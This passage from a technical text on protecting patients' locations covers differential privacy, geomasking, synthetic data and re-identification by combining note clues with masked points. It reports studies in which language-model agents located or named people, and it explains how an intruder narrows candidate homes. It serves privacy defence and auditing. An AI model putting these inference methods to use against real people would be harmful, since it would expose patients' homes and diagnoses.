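The same must hold with the two sides swapped. The data holder chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more protection. If ε is 0.5, the factor is 1.65, so an intruder who thought it 50% likely that a neighbour was in the file could become at most 62% sure. Going from 50% to 90%, which Garfinkel and colleagues count as a disclosure, would require a ninefold change in the odds, so ε would have to be at least 2.2.

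For a simple count, the noise usually comes from a Laplace distribution and has an average error of 1/ε. With ε at 0.5, each count would be off by about two patients on average. That is enough to spoil the earlier subtraction of 29 from 31, which exposed two HIV patients above the ferry. The error in the difference would have a standard deviation of 4, so an intruder couldn't tell a true difference of two from none.

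An error of two hardly matters in a count of 400 but can reduce a count of three to one. *Impacts of census differential privacy for small-area disease mapping* makes this point about the 2020 US census, for which the Census Bureau planned to add noise at six levels, from the nation down to the block. Krzyzanowski and Manson report that such noise raised the calculated death rate for Black residents of one Texas county by about 32% and lowered the rate for Hispanic residents of one Virginia county by about 18%. The rates for white residents barely changed. A health department comparing these groups could find a disparity that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

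The mathematics doesn't determine what ε should be. When NIST, the US standards agency, published its guidelines on differential privacy in 2025, its scientist Gary Howarth said there was "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness".

### A limit that grows with distance

Ordinary differential privacy hides too much when the thing to publish is one person's location. The published point would have to be almost equally likely whether the patient lived in Port Ellery or 1,000 km away, which would make it useless. Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Geo-Indistinguishability*, therefore let the limit depend on the distance between two possible homes, x and x′:

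P(z | home at x) ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × P(z | home at x′)

Here z is the published point and d(x, x′) is the distance between the homes. Only nearby homes must be hard to tell apart. Because ε multiplies a distance, it is measured per unit of distance, so 0.1 per metre is the same as 100 per kilometre. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) points out that these values are not comparable with those of ordinary differential privacy.

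To meet this requirement, Andrés and colleagues use planar Laplace noise. The software picks a random direction and a random distance, so that the chance of landing on any particular spot falls exponentially with its distance r from the home:

density at distance r = (ε² / 2π) × e^(−εr)

A ring at distance r has a circumference of 2πr, so the probability density of the distance itself is ε² × r × e^(−εr). Multiplying this by r and integrating gives the mean displacement:

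mean = ε² × ∫ r² e^(−εr) dr = ε² × 2/ε³ = 2/ε

If the hospital wants a factor of at most 4 between homes 200 m apart, it sets ε to ln 4 / 200, or about 0.0069 per metre. The mean displacement is then 2/ε, or about 289 m. The limit on the factor quadruples with every additional 200 m, so it is 16 for homes 400 m apart and 4⁵ = 1,024 for homes 1 km apart.

The noise has no minimum or maximum distance. Of the 2,000 patients in Area 12, about 95 would move less than 50 m and about 15 would move more than 1 km. An intruder can't tell which points hardly moved. Donut masks were designed to prevent such short moves, but anyone who knows a donut's settings can rule out every home outside the ring. A Gaussian mask doesn't meet the requirement either, because the factor between two homes grows without limit as the published point lands farther away.

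Some points will fall in the harbour. If the hospital redraws them until they fall on land, the exponent in the limit can double, so the factor of 4 could become 16. Moving them to the nearest land is safer because that step uses only the noisy point, so it can't reveal anything more about the home.

### What the point adds to earlier knowledge

An intruder who is choosing between two homes, A and B, starts with some odds and updates them after seeing the published point. If the point is a metres from A and b metres from B, Bayes' rule gives

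odds of A after = odds of A before × e^(ε × (b − a))

The difference b − a is at most the distance between the homes. It reaches that limit when the point lies on the line through both homes, on the far side of A from B. If the point is equally far from both homes, the odds don't change.

Suppose A and B are 200 m apart. If the intruder had no preference between them, the odds on A can rise from 1:1 to at most 4:1, a probability of 80%. If a colleague's remark had already made A nine times as likely as B, the odds can rise to at most 36:1, or 97%. They can also fall, but only to 9:4, so A would still be more likely. If the intruder was already certain, the point would not change that.

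Andrés and colleagues describe how a published location can make vague prior knowledge precise, even with noise added. If someone knows that a person is at an airport but not which one, any published point accurate enough to be useful reveals the city and therefore the airport. This does not violate the noise's guarantee, which does not prevent someone from distinguishing between airports hundreds of kilometres apart.

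The limit is more reassuring when the intruder already knows roughly where to look. If the 60 homes on a 200 m street are equally likely, each starts with a probability of 1.7%, and the point cannot raise any of them above 6.7%.

The guarantee depends on distance and ignores how many homes are nearby. If homes are evenly spread with density λ and the intruder knows nothing else, the probability that the patient lives in a home exactly at the published point is about ε²/(2πλ). In Area 12, with 2,000 homes per km², that is 0.4%, or one in 260. In farmland with 20 homes per km², the formula gives 38%, though it is only a rough guide with so few homes. Reducing the farmland probability to one in 260 would require an ε ten times smaller and a mean displacement of 2.9 km. The hospital can use a different ε for each published area. It shouldn't adjust ε to each patient's surroundings without publishing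 the area, because a point far from any town would then suggest a rural patient, and the limit would no longer hold when comparing a home in town with one in the country.

### How repeated releases use up the limit

Each independently masked copy multiplies the odds again, so n copies with the same ε give a combined limit of nε. The last column shows the average distance the hospital would have to move the points to keep the total factor at 4.

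| Copies of the same home | Limit for homes 200 m apart | Mean displacement for a total factor of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 289 m |
| 2 | 16 | 577 m |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1.4 km |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 2.9 km |

These are worst cases, since the copies will rarely all point to the same home. Reusing one masked point per home avoids the problem here too, including when a mother and son who live together both appear in the file.

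The ε values of all the points in a GPS track add up, and the total soon becomes too large for the limit to be meaningful. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* calls the protection of complete tracks an open problem.

### Replacing words at random

Some programs apply differential privacy to text by replacing words at random. One of them, DP-MLM, takes each word in turn, uses a language model to score possible replacements, and picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. A smaller ε makes the choice more random.

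The value of ε is a poor guide to how well such a program protects a text. In *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026) ran six programs on a customer's comment that ended with a request not to share their name. With ε set to 1,000, one program returned the comment almost word for word, while another produced a sentence about the White House. The researchers then had a language model guess which of two texts each output came from. Its guesses were close to chance for programs that apply ε to a whole sentence, though the output of these programs was often useless. It guessed correctly much more often for programs that apply ε to each word, partly because the values add up, so a 20-word sentence uses 20ε.

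In *DP-IPI*, Baroud, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) tried word-by-word rewriting on hospital admission notes. At their strictest setting for DP-MLM, ε was 25 for each word, which allows the probability of a given replacement to differ by a factor of up to e²⁵, or about 72 billion, depending on the original word. A limit that high guarantees almost no protection, so the evidence of protection has to come from simulated attacks.

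Their own method, DP-IPI, looks for indirect identifiers, such as family details or a job, and rewrites only those. In the test, a language model wrote a short description of each patient from the original note. An attacking program learned to match these descriptions to patients, then tried to do the same with new descriptions based on the rewritten notes. The table gives the results at each method's strictest setting. The second column shows how well a program could predict the patient's procedures from the note, where 50 is no better than guessing.

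| Version of the notes | Predicting procedures (AUC) | Similarity to the original (0 to 1) | Right patient among 50 | Right patient among 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-identified only | 80.1 | – | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| DP-IPI | 80.1 | 0.98 | 26.0% | 8.0% |
| DP-MLM on every word | 66.9 | 0.80 | 26.8% | 10.0% |
| SANTEXT, an older method, on every word | 56.3 | 0.44 | 4.0% | 0.2% |

SANTEXT reduced the attack's success on 500 patients to chance, but left the notes nearly useless for prediction. DP-IPI protected patients about as well as DP-MLM did and kept almost all the clinical value. The attack was easier than a real one because the intruder's knowledge came from the notes, including the medical details that DP-IPI does not change. But Baroud and colleagues say that intruders with full texts to compare are much harder to stop. They did not measure how well the rewriting hid location.

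The paper's rewrites of an invented note contain errors that the similarity scores do not capture. DP-MLM changed "methadone" to "meth". DP-IPI kept "methadone" but changed a history of smoking a pack a day for 30 years to "Alcohol 1ppd x 50 months", a serious error in the record of a man with chronic lung disease. It also changed the location of his home from near "the old steel mill" to near an "unused electric mine", which hides the mill but still suggests a disused industrial site.

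DP-IPI can also miss clues, and its guarantee doesn't cover words that its detector overlooks. In a test set, the detector found 95% of the references to hospitals and staff but only 37% of the "circumstances", a group that might include the ferry steps in record 3.

Random rewriting loses meaning even without such errors. *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) scored rewritten sentences on their similarity to reference versions, with a maximum of 1. A single rewrite by GPT-4, which has no formal guarantee, scored 0.57, while DP-MLM scored 0.49 and another private method scored 0.17. The adversarial rewriting described earlier seems a better choice for the Port Ellery notes, because a guarantee this loose is a poor reason to accept a false medical history.

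### Synthetic patients

A data holder can also fit a statistical model to the real file and publish records drawn from the model, replacing every column or only the most revealing ones. In *Multiple imputation for sharing precise geographies in public use data*, Wang and Reiter (2012) did this with records of deaths in Durham, North Carolina. They modeled where people with particular characteristics tended to live and drew new coordinates from the model.

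They recommend releasing several synthetic versions, so that researchers can see how much their results vary from one to the next. A researcher analyses each of the m versions separately and averages the results. The variance of that average is

average variance within a version + (variance between versions) / m

Releasing several synthetic versions of a dataset is less dangerous than releasing several masked copies. The average of many synthetic homes for a 34-year-old woman with asthma approaches the middle of the area where the model places such women, which may not be near her own home. But if the model follows the data too closely, that group may include only her and a few others, and Wang and Reiter warn that releasing more versions may increase the risk.

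Synthetic data preserve only the relationships included in the model that generates them. If Port Ellery's model related homes to age and sex but left out diagnosis, a real cluster of asthma beside the brewery would vanish from the synthetic data. A researcher couldn't discover the omission from the file, so Wang and Reiter advise data holders to describe what the model covers.

*Synthesizing geocodes to facilitate access to detailed geographical information* (Drechsler and Hu, 2018) tested several models on 3.3 million workers in Bavaria. One model sorts people with similar characteristics into small groups, some with as few as seven members, and assigns each person a home location from their group. Smaller groups preserve local patterns better but make it easier to work out who lives where. Because the model reuses real coordinates, every synthetic point is the real home of someone in the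 file. This reveals little in a register of the whole workforce, but it would be a serious disclosure in a file of HIV patients.

Drechsler and Hu also found that grouping homes into larger areas before creating the synthetic data added little protection, while replacing other columns as well, such as occupation or wage, added more. Synthetic data can also carry a formal privacy guarantee. The US Census Bureau's commuting map, OnTheMap, uses synthetic homes that satisfy a form of differential privacy, but its model had to handle only two variables, home and workplace.

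The safest synthetic files preserve almost no relationships between columns. Raab, McCall and Cavin (2025), in *Four checks for low-fidelity synthetic data*, discuss files in which the data holder generates each column separately. Age, for example, is then unrelated to diagnosis, so researchers can't use the file to find results, but they can use it to write and test their code.

Even these files can reveal information about real people. A single unusual value, such as an exact income, may show that a particular person is in the original data. A synthetic row may also happen to match a real patient who is unique in the original data, and Raab and colleagues recommend removing such rows. False matches can do harm too. If the file includes a synthetic 52-year-old woman in Area 15 with HIV, a neighbour who thinks the data are real may wrongly conclude that a woman they know has HIV. Raab and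 colleagues therefore make it their first check that the file name and every column name contain the word "synthetic".

### Controlling who works with the real data

The hospital can also keep the true addresses and restrict who uses them. It can require recipients to sign a data-use agreement, have them work inside a secure research environment, or run the analyses for them.

| Arrangement | Risk it removes or reduces | Risk that remains | Whom it shuts out |
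|---|---|---|---|
| Data-use agreement | Casual misuse by recipients, who face penalties | Accidental leaks, theft and recognition of someone in the file | People without an institution that can sign |
| Secure research environment | Copies of the file on other people's computers | Recognition by an approved user, and results that reveal a patient | People who can't travel, or can't wait for approval |
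| Analysis by the data holder | Outsiders seeing individual records | Results that reveal a patient | People who need to explore the data or check their models |

A data-use agreement can forbid recipients to try to identify anyone, but it can't prevent mistakes. Researchers using UK Biobank data, for example, accidentally put participants' data online. A secure environment makes such a leak much less likely because the file never leaves it. An approved researcher could still recognise a neighbour, so the records inside still need de-identification. Staff also have to check every table and map before releasing it.

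Restricted access takes time and often travel. Wang and Reiter describe months of proposals and background checks before researchers gain access, and some people live too far from a secure site to use one. *An overview of data protection strategies for individual-level geocoded data* (Steffen, Körner and Drechsler, 2025) reports that outside researchers typically have very limited access, or none, to records with exact locations. In 2018 the German institute behind the Bavarian data gave outsiders only a 2% sample, with no location more exact than a county.

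When the data holder runs the analysis, the researcher sends a question or some code and receives only the results. Ajayakumar and colleagues describe software agents that would automate this. They consider the risk of re-identification much lower than with masked points, but in 2019 few organisations had the secure systems needed. The results can still reveal information about individuals. Someone who asks for the average distance from the brewery for all asthma patients, and then for all but the 34-year-old woman, can calculate her exact distance if they know how many patients there are. The hospital can refuse such pairs of questions, or add differentially private noise to every answer and stop answering when the total ε reaches a set limit.

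The hospital could combine two of these methods for the brewery study. An outside specialist would write the code using a synthetic file with independent columns, and the hospital would run it on the true addresses and release only rounded results. No real record would leave the hospital, and the specialist wouldn't have to travel. The hospital would still need somebody who could run the code and recognise a result that exposes a patient.

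## What happens when text clues are combined with a hidden location

A masked point and a clinical note may each leave an intruder with more than a thousand possible homes, but far fewer homes will fit both. In the Port Ellery table, an intruder who knows that the mask was a 200 to 500 m donut can narrow the patient's home in record 3 to about 1,300 homes around the masked point. The note, which mentions steps up from the ferry, narrows it to about 1,500. If only 100 homes are in both groups, the patient lives in one of them.

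In 2008, Cassa and colleagues remarked that any column whose values aren't random could help an intruder estimate the true coordinates more exactly, even if the column contains no geographical information, but they did not test this. An intruder at the time would have had to work out how each detail varied by location, whereas a language model can now make a rough estimate from a single sentence.

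### The combination formula

Few clues are as clear as the ferry steps, so the calculation has to work with probabilities. Let x be a home, t the text and z the published point. The rules of conditional probability give

P(x | t, z) = P(x | t) × P(z | x, t) / P(z | t)

Masking software normally works from the address and a random number, without reading the note. For a given home, the text therefore provides no information about where the point will land, and P(z | x, t) is the same as P(z | x). The denominator is the same for every home and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. That leaves

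P(x | t, z) ∝ P(x | t) × P(z | x)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The intruder multiplies each home's probability given the text by the probability that the mask would move that home to the published point, then divides by the total for all homes.

In *Protecting Location Privacy*, Shokri, Theodorakopoulos and colleagues (2012) apply the same formula to people who share their location with a phone app. Instead of having text clues, the intruder knows how often the person uses the app in each part of a city. They argue that tests that ignore such knowledge overestimate how much privacy a mask provides.

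The formula also covers aggregation. If the hospital publishes an area code, P(z | x) is 1 for every home in the area and 0 for every home outside it. The intruder keeps the probabilities inferred from the text for homes in the area and rescales them so they add up to 1.

An intruder can misuse the formula by counting the same evidence twice. If a language model is given the area code or the masked point along with the note, its estimate already reflects them, and multiplying by P(z | x) again makes the result too confident. The simplified formula also fails if the hospital moves points farther for patients with revealing notes. The displacement then depends on the text, so the intruder needs the full version, with P(z | x, t).

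### Effective k

Suppose masking leaves 100 equally likely homes. Based on the note, there is a 70% chance that the patient lives in a neighbourhood containing 10 of them. Each of those 10 homes now has a 7% chance of being the patient's, up from 1%, and each of the other 90 has about a 0.33% chance.

The candidate set still contains 100 homes, but the patient is much easier to find. Effective k expresses the change as the number of equally likely candidates that would leave the intruder just as uncertain. One way to calculate it uses only the most likely home:

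effective k = 1 / (highest probability) = 1 / 0.07 ≈ 14

The other way uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that takes every candidate into account:

H = −Σ p × ln p = −(10 × 0.07 × ln 0.07 + 90 × 0.00333 × ln 0.00333) ≈ 3.573

effective k = e^H = e^3.573 ≈ 36

Both methods give 100 when all 100 homes are equally likely. They differ here because the first measures the chance that a single guess is right, while the second also counts the 90 less likely homes the intruder would have to search if the patient didn't live in any of the first 10. An intruder who could check 10 homes would find the patient 70% of the time, compared with 10% without the note.

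The hospital should use the lower figure, because entropy can hide a serious risk to one patient. If one home has a probability of 50% and 99 others share the rest, the entropy method gives an effective k of about 20. The first method gives 2, because an intruder who picks the most likely home will be right half the time.

Neither figure shows whether the intruder's probabilities are correct. *Quantifying Location Privacy* compared entropy and k-anonymity with the success of simulated intruders and found that neither tracked it satisfactorily. It recommends measuring the intruder's average error instead. In the example, if only 40% of patients with such notes live in the neighbourhood, the best guess is right 4% of the time, which corresponds to a k of 25. Someone who relied on the model's 70% would be too confident.

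### How the point makes a vague note clearer

The 70% in this example applied to the 100 homes left after masking. A model that reads only the note has to consider the whole city, so the same 70% reveals much more.

Suppose the neighbourhood has 1,500 homes, 10 of them among the 100 that the mask leaves. The model spreads 70% over those 1,500 homes and 30% over the other 188,500 in Port Ellery. Each home in the neighbourhood therefore starts with 0.047%, and each home elsewhere with 0.00016%. Restricting both groups to the 100 homes gives

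10 × 0.047% / (10 × 0.047% + 90 × 0.00016%) ≈ 97%

Each of the 10 homes now has a probability of 9.7%, so effective k, based on the most likely home, is about 10. The masked point has ruled out nearly all the places that made up the other 30%.

A vague clue can reveal much more about where a patient lives when it is combined with a masked point. If a note mentions a swimming pool and the city has five, the note alone leaves five possible neighbourhoods, but only one of the pools may be near the masked point. The point can also show that a clue is misleading. If no home near the pool could have produced the masked point, the patient may work at the pool or visit a relative nearby.

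### Why scale matters

A clue helps an intruder only if it fits some of the remaining homes better than others. The table shows how many homes remain when the intruder is certain of the clue. In this example, the hospital's state has 2 million homes, and the school and the street are in Area 12. All the numbers are invented.

| Clue in the note | Only the state published | Area 12 published | 200 to 500 m donut |
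|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000,000 | 16,000 | 1,300 |
| The city | 190,000 | 16,000 | 1,300 |
| A local school | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| One street | 60 | 60 | 40 |

A clue to the city doesn't narrow the search under a 500 m mask, because all the homes in the ring are in Port Ellery, but it removes much of the protection from publishing only the state. The borough predictions from New York's clinical notes would also do little to narrow the search under such a mask, except near a borough boundary. A clue to a local school narrows the search in all three cases. If the note reveals the street, publishing only the state protects the patient almost as well as the donut mask does, because nearly all the remaining protection comes from the number of homes on the street.

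*On the Privacy Implications of Location Semantics* (Ağır, Huguenin and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who reports being at a cinema somewhere within a large area. If there is only one cinema in the area, the area's size gives no protection. Extending the area to include a second cinema leaves two possibilities, even if it contains thousands of other buildings.

They also describe the reverse problem. If a hospital takes up most of the published area, a reader can guess that the person is in hospital without knowing exactly where. A masked home point could similarly suggest that someone lives in a hostel or care home if most of the homes within the masking distance were in one.

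### A 20,000-person area

Safe Harbor's minimum of 20,000 residents can also protect patients much less than it appears to. For example, in an area of exactly 20,000 people, the text might make it 80% likely that the patient lives in a town of 1,000.

| | Probability for each person | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the text | 0.005% | 1 in 20,000 |
| In the town | 0.08% | 1 in 1,250 |
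| Elsewhere in the area | 0.001% | 1 in 95,000 |

Combining text clues with a hidden location reduces effective k from 20,000 to 1,250 when measured by the probability of the most likely person, or to about 2,970 when measured by entropy. An intruder who knew nothing else would still find it hard to pick one person out of 1,250.

But health records usually include age and sex. As Weatherhead and colleagues explain, Safe Harbor requires hospitals to group only ages over 89, so a record may show that the patient is a 34-year-old woman. If 160 such women live in the area and eight of them live in the town, each of the eight has a 10% probability of being the patient. The text reduces effective k from 160 to 10, just below the smallest nonzero count that the Medicare agency allows in a published table.

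### When the intruder already knows the person

A minimum group size can fail in a similar way. Suppose 11 patients in the file share a borough, age band and sex. A neighbour knows that one of them is a woman who lives above the ferry, and wants to find her record. Without the notes, each record has a 1 in 11 chance of being hers.

One of the notes mentions the steps up from the ferry, and the other ten contain no location clue. Area 12 has 16,000 homes, of which 1,500 are above the ferry, so that note makes her home 16,000 / 1,500, or about 10.7, times as likely to be the one behind the record. The notes without clues leave the odds for the other records unchanged. The chance that the ferry record is hers is therefore

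10.7 / (10.7 + 10) ≈ 52%

Effective k has fallen from 11 to about 2. The calculation assumes the other patients are equally likely to live anywhere in the borough. If the file also contained masked points, the neighbour could rule out any record whose point was too far from the woman's home.

The hospital can't prevent this by raising the minimum slightly. With 20 records in the group, the chance would still be about 36%. Removing the ferry from the note would bring the chance back to 1 in 20.

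### How each technique holds up

When text is attached, the masks differ mainly in how P(z | x), the probability that home x produces the published point z, varies from home to home. With a circle or donut that draws points evenly by area, every home within range of the published point is equally likely to have produced it, so the text alone determines which home is most likely.

A donut has an additional weakness when the text has already narrowed the search to a few neighbouring homes. Either the inner or the outer edge of the ring may run between those homes and rule out all but one or two, while a circle has only one edge that can do this.

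A Gaussian mask makes homes near the published point more likely without ruling out distant ones. With a standard deviation of 300 m in each direction, a home 200 m from the published point is about six times as likely to have produced it as a home 600 m away. If a text clue fits the farther home more than six times as well as the nearer one, the farther home becomes the better guess.

With location swapping, P(z | x) depends on how many addresses the software could have moved the patient to. If one home has 50 eligible addresses around it and another has 200, a given eligible address is four times as likely to have come from the first. Zhang, Freundschuh and colleagues (2017) choose the new address from places with similar geographic characteristics. This keeps the map realistic, but the new address may then reveal what kind of place the patient lives in.

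Unlike donut masking, geo-indistinguishable noise guarantees a limit on how much the masked point can add to what the text has already revealed. With the setting used earlier, the point can change the odds between two homes 200 m apart by a factor of at most 4.

*Is Geo-Indistinguishability What You Are Looking for?* (2017) stresses that the guarantee is relative to what the intruder already knows, so the limit does not apply to what the intruder learns from the text.

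| Technique | What it still hides when text is attached | Clue that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Large area, such as a state | The town, if the text fits the whole area equally well | A city, town or regional event |
| Small area, such as a borough | The street and building | A school, landmark or bus stop within the area |
| Minimum group size (k) | Which record is the person's, if all the notes are equally vague | A detail in one note that fits the person and few others |
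| Circle | Which home within reach is the right one | A landmark close to only a few of those homes |
| Donut | The same, though homes inside the hole are ruled out | The same, or a small group of homes that the ring cuts through |
| Gaussian mask | Which of many homes is right, with nearer ones more likely | A clue strong enough to outweigh the distance |
| Location swapping | Which nearby address is the real one | A type of building or setting that few nearby addresses share |
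| Geo-indistinguishable noise | Which of several neighbouring homes is right, up to the chosen factor | A detail of the home itself, such as being opposite the school |

No technique in the table protects a patient whose note describes the building. For weaker clues, geo-indistinguishable noise has the clearest advantage, because its limit holds whatever the text contains. But a factor of 4 over 200 m is still a loose limit, and a stricter one would move the points farther.

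Ağır and colleagues suggest hiding the location and the description together, so that the description fits more than one place in the published area. For record 3, the hospital could enlarge the mask until it included a second flight of steps from the water, but the city may not have one. Changing the note to "breathless when climbing steps" would reduce the data's usefulness to researchers much less than moving the point several kilometres.

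### What researchers have tested

The formula shows how an intruder can combine two clues, but not how often real notes contain clues precise enough to help find a home. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a current language model on masked home locations paired with patients' notes.

In *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS*, Subramanian and Jain (2026) reviewed work up to January 2026 on the risks of using language models with geographical data. Their example of location inference, which they label as predating language models, is a 2018 incident in which a map from the fitness app Strava revealed movements at military bases. They found few field tests of proposed safeguards. Abdollahi Lorestani and colleagues survey language models mainly as tools for analysing geographical data, and say that these tools may not directly address privacy.

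Masis and O'Connor warn that methods like theirs could help locate people from social media posts, and point to research on geomasking as a way to protect privacy. But geomasking changes only the coordinates, so a model that reads the post would still have the clues in its text.

The closest experiment to the missing one is in *Can Knowledge of Demographics and Privacy Parameters Break Location Privacy?*, by Schneider, Nanayakkara and colleagues. They added planar Laplace noise to the real home addresses of about 330,000 registered voters in North Carolina, most of them in Charlotte, and then used a program to try to recover each address. For every nearby place, the program multiplied a probability based on what people usually do there by the probability that the noise would have moved that place to the published point. This is the combination formula, with general knowledge about places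 instead of a note about the patient.

The table gives the best result that they list for each amount of noise. The mean displacement follows from ε by the formula 2/ε.

| ε per metre | Mean displacement | Homes found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,000 m | 0.03% |
| 0.005 | 400 m | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 200 m | 1.1% |
| 0.05 | 40 m | 14.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 m | 35.6% |
| 0.5 | 4 m | 97.2% |

When the average displacement was 400 m, about the same as the donut's, the program found roughly one home in 300. That rate is reassuring for a file without text. Rural homes were easier to find than urban ones, as expected from the lower density.

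The program also had some of the voters' personal details, such as age, sex, race and ethnicity. Schneider and colleagues had expected these to improve its guesses, but they generally didn't, probably because the program used them only to estimate what type of place someone would visit. It treated all places of the same type as equally likely, so a person's age could favour a school over an office but not one house over the one next door. A note about the ferry steps does favour some houses over others. If a note correctly narrowed the search to a tenth of the nearby homes, the formula suggests that the success rate would rise about tenfold, to around 3% at 400 m, though nobody has tested this.

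Schneider and colleagues advise against publishing ε, because their attacks worked much better when the program was given its true value. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of secrecy. In one of the attacks without the true value, the program picked ε at random from 0 to 5 per metre, which usually implied that the noise had moved points by only a metre or two. A real intruder would notice points in the harbour and guess a larger displacement.

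The experiment by Ağır and colleagues did use a description of each particular place. It covered more than a thousand Foursquare users in six large cities in North America and Europe. A simulated intruder saw a blurred version of each location and knew something about the user's past movements. When users also disclosed the exact type of venue, such as a burger restaurant, the intruder's average error fell from 420 m to 190 m.

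That is a reduction of 55%. If the search area shrinks with the square of the error, it fell by about 80%. The researchers consider their results a lower limit on the harm, because the intruder used a simple model of how people move. But the venue types were accurate labels from Foursquare's list, whereas a language model would have to infer them from a note and would sometimes be wrong. The locations were also places people had visited, and a city has far fewer burger restaurants than homes.

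These experiments support the idea that an extra description makes a hidden location easier to find. They don't show how large the effect would be for clinical notes, which may contain no location clue or one that fits only a single house.

### Coordinates released without text

A file of coordinates without text carries a different risk, because an intruder has to get the additional clues from maps, directories and other public sources. Thees and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this. They recruited 43 people in Switzerland who consented to the use of their home and work addresses, and simulated three weeks of phone location data around those addresses. The data included realistic GPS errors and invented leisure stops but were not geomasked.

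Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched public sources and correctly named 18 of the 43 people (42%). They gave only one wrong name. The researchers had searched the web themselves and judged 25 of the participants identifiable, and the agents named 72% of those. On average, the search cost $2.24 and took 17 minutes per person. Thees and colleagues compare this with a 2007 study that looked up drivers' inferred home locations in a free online directory and named about 5% of 172 people.

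The agents also came close to identifying some of the people they missed. For two people, they found the right household but could not tell which member it was. For two others, they found the right name but rejected it because the evidence seemed too weak. An intruder willing to accept more mistakes would have named those two.

The sample was small and not random. Many participants were easy to look up, with 33 of the 43 named on a company website and 19 listed in a public residential register. About half lived in buildings with several households, which made it harder to identify one person.

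A geomask should make such an attack much harder if the data holder moves each address only once. In Area 12, a 200 to 500 m donut would leave about 1,300 possible homes. A directory might supply names for many of them, but the masked point alone would give the agents little reason to choose one. In the Swiss test, the agents could check a name against the person's workplace. An occupation or employer column in a health file could allow the same check, so removing the notes does not remove every clue.

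Lermen and colleagues tested agents on text, and Thees and colleagues tested them on coordinates, but neither study combined the two. An intruder whose file contained both could use the text to choose among the homes around the masked point, then search for the resident's name.

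## Testing a release with a language model before publishing it

Nobody has published a success rate for intruders who combine notes with masked points, so the hospital can't look up the risk of its own release. It can estimate that risk by having a language model infer where each patient lives from the protected file, then comparing the answers with the real addresses.

The UK's ICO already tells organisations to run a similar test, checking whether a "motivated intruder" could identify anyone. It lists AI chatbots among the tools the intruder might use. The intruder can also search the internet and public records, and may question people who know the patient. A language model can't imitate that questioning, so using one covers only part of the ICO's test.

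### Approval and approved systems

The test uses real notes and addresses, and if it succeeds it produces a list of where people with particular illnesses live. The hospital should therefore first get approval from its ethics or privacy board and decide who may see the results and when to delete them.

In the Texas Children's Hospital study, Palacios and colleagues had ethics approval and used a commercial model through a cloud service whose contract barred it from keeping the notes or training on them. A hospital without such a contract can run an openly available model on its own computers, if it has the hardware. Using an open model need not make the test much weaker. *AgentDoxx* compared 15 model configurations on 822 synthetic interviews based on real people, and two of the five most accurate used openly available models.

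The hospital can avoid sending patients' details to a search company by testing the effect of web search with volunteers instead, as Thees and colleagues did in Switzerland, or by having the model search a stored copy of local news and directories.

### How many patients to test

Suppose the model tries to locate n randomly chosen patients and fails every time. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

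p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Patients tested, none located | The true rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the model has no successes in 300 attempts, the true rate could still be 1%, which would mean 200 exposed people in a file of 20,000 patients. With three successes in 300, the true rate could be as high as 2.6%.

A random sample also gives little information about small groups. If 4% of the patients live in the countryside, a sample of 300 will include about 12 of them, and even if the model finds none of the 12, the true rate could still be 22%. The hospital should draw a separate sample of about 300 from each group it worries about, such as rural patients and those with rare diseases, or test the whole group if it is smaller. It should not pool these samples with the random one when estimating the overall rate,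 because they over-represent patients who are easy to find.

Testing every patient may be affordable if the model only reads the notes. At the price Staab and colleagues paid for GPT-4, testing 20,000 patients would cost about $770. Testing them with agents that search the web would cost about $45,000 at the Swiss test's rate, so it makes more sense to use agents on a sample.

The test should give the model all of a patient's notes together if the release would let an intruder link them. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of hospital discharge summaries in Edinburgh, which found that having several records from one patient increases the risk of re-identification. The paper also says that a scrubbing program could easily miss a revealing detail such as living on the 14th floor of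 a council block with a broken lift.

### What to record

The hospital should give the model everything an intruder would have, including the name of the city and any published description of the mask. The model should estimate how likely a person is to live in each neighbourhood, street or home, whereas *AgentDoxx* and most similar tests require the person's name. The hospital can then run the test with the location data alone, the notes alone and both together, using the combination formula for the last. Comparing the three results shows which part of the release exposes people.

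Accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. The invented results below are for 300 patients from Area 12, in a release that includes the notes and the area code but no masked points. The baseline is to always guess the neighbourhood or street with the most homes in the area.

| Level | Guess from the number of homes | Model with the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Borough | 100% (already published) | 100% |
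| Neighbourhood | 9.4% | 15% |
| Street | 0.4% | 3% |
| Address | 0.006% | 1% |

Guessing would get more than half as many neighbourhoods right as the model did, so the model's 15% is less impressive than it looks. The street and address results are more worrying, because guessing almost never finds the right street or address. For a release with masked points, the model should be compared with the best guess from the masked point alone.

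The hospital should also record how far each estimate is from the true home. It should report the number of estimates that fall within, say, 100 m as well as the median distance, which can be misleading on its own.

Finally, the test should check whether the model's confidence predicts its accuracy. If it does, an intruder can ignore the doubtful answers, so even a model that is usually wrong can endanger the few people it identifies with high confidence. In *AgentDoxx*, between 18% and 45% of all the names proposed by six of the configurations were correct, but among the names marked as high-confidence, 89% to 97% were correct.

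### How an average hides exposed patients

As with group sizes, the average risk can be low even when a few patients are exposed. If the model identifies ten of 1,000 homes with certainty and has a 1 in 500 chance of identifying each of the others, the average risk is only 1.2%, even though ten patients have no protection.

The hospital should therefore calculate effective k for each patient and start with the lowest values. Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026) propose a similar method in *Conformal Privacy Auditing* for when the model's probabilities are unreliable. It works out how large each candidate set must be by using patients whose homes the hospital knows.

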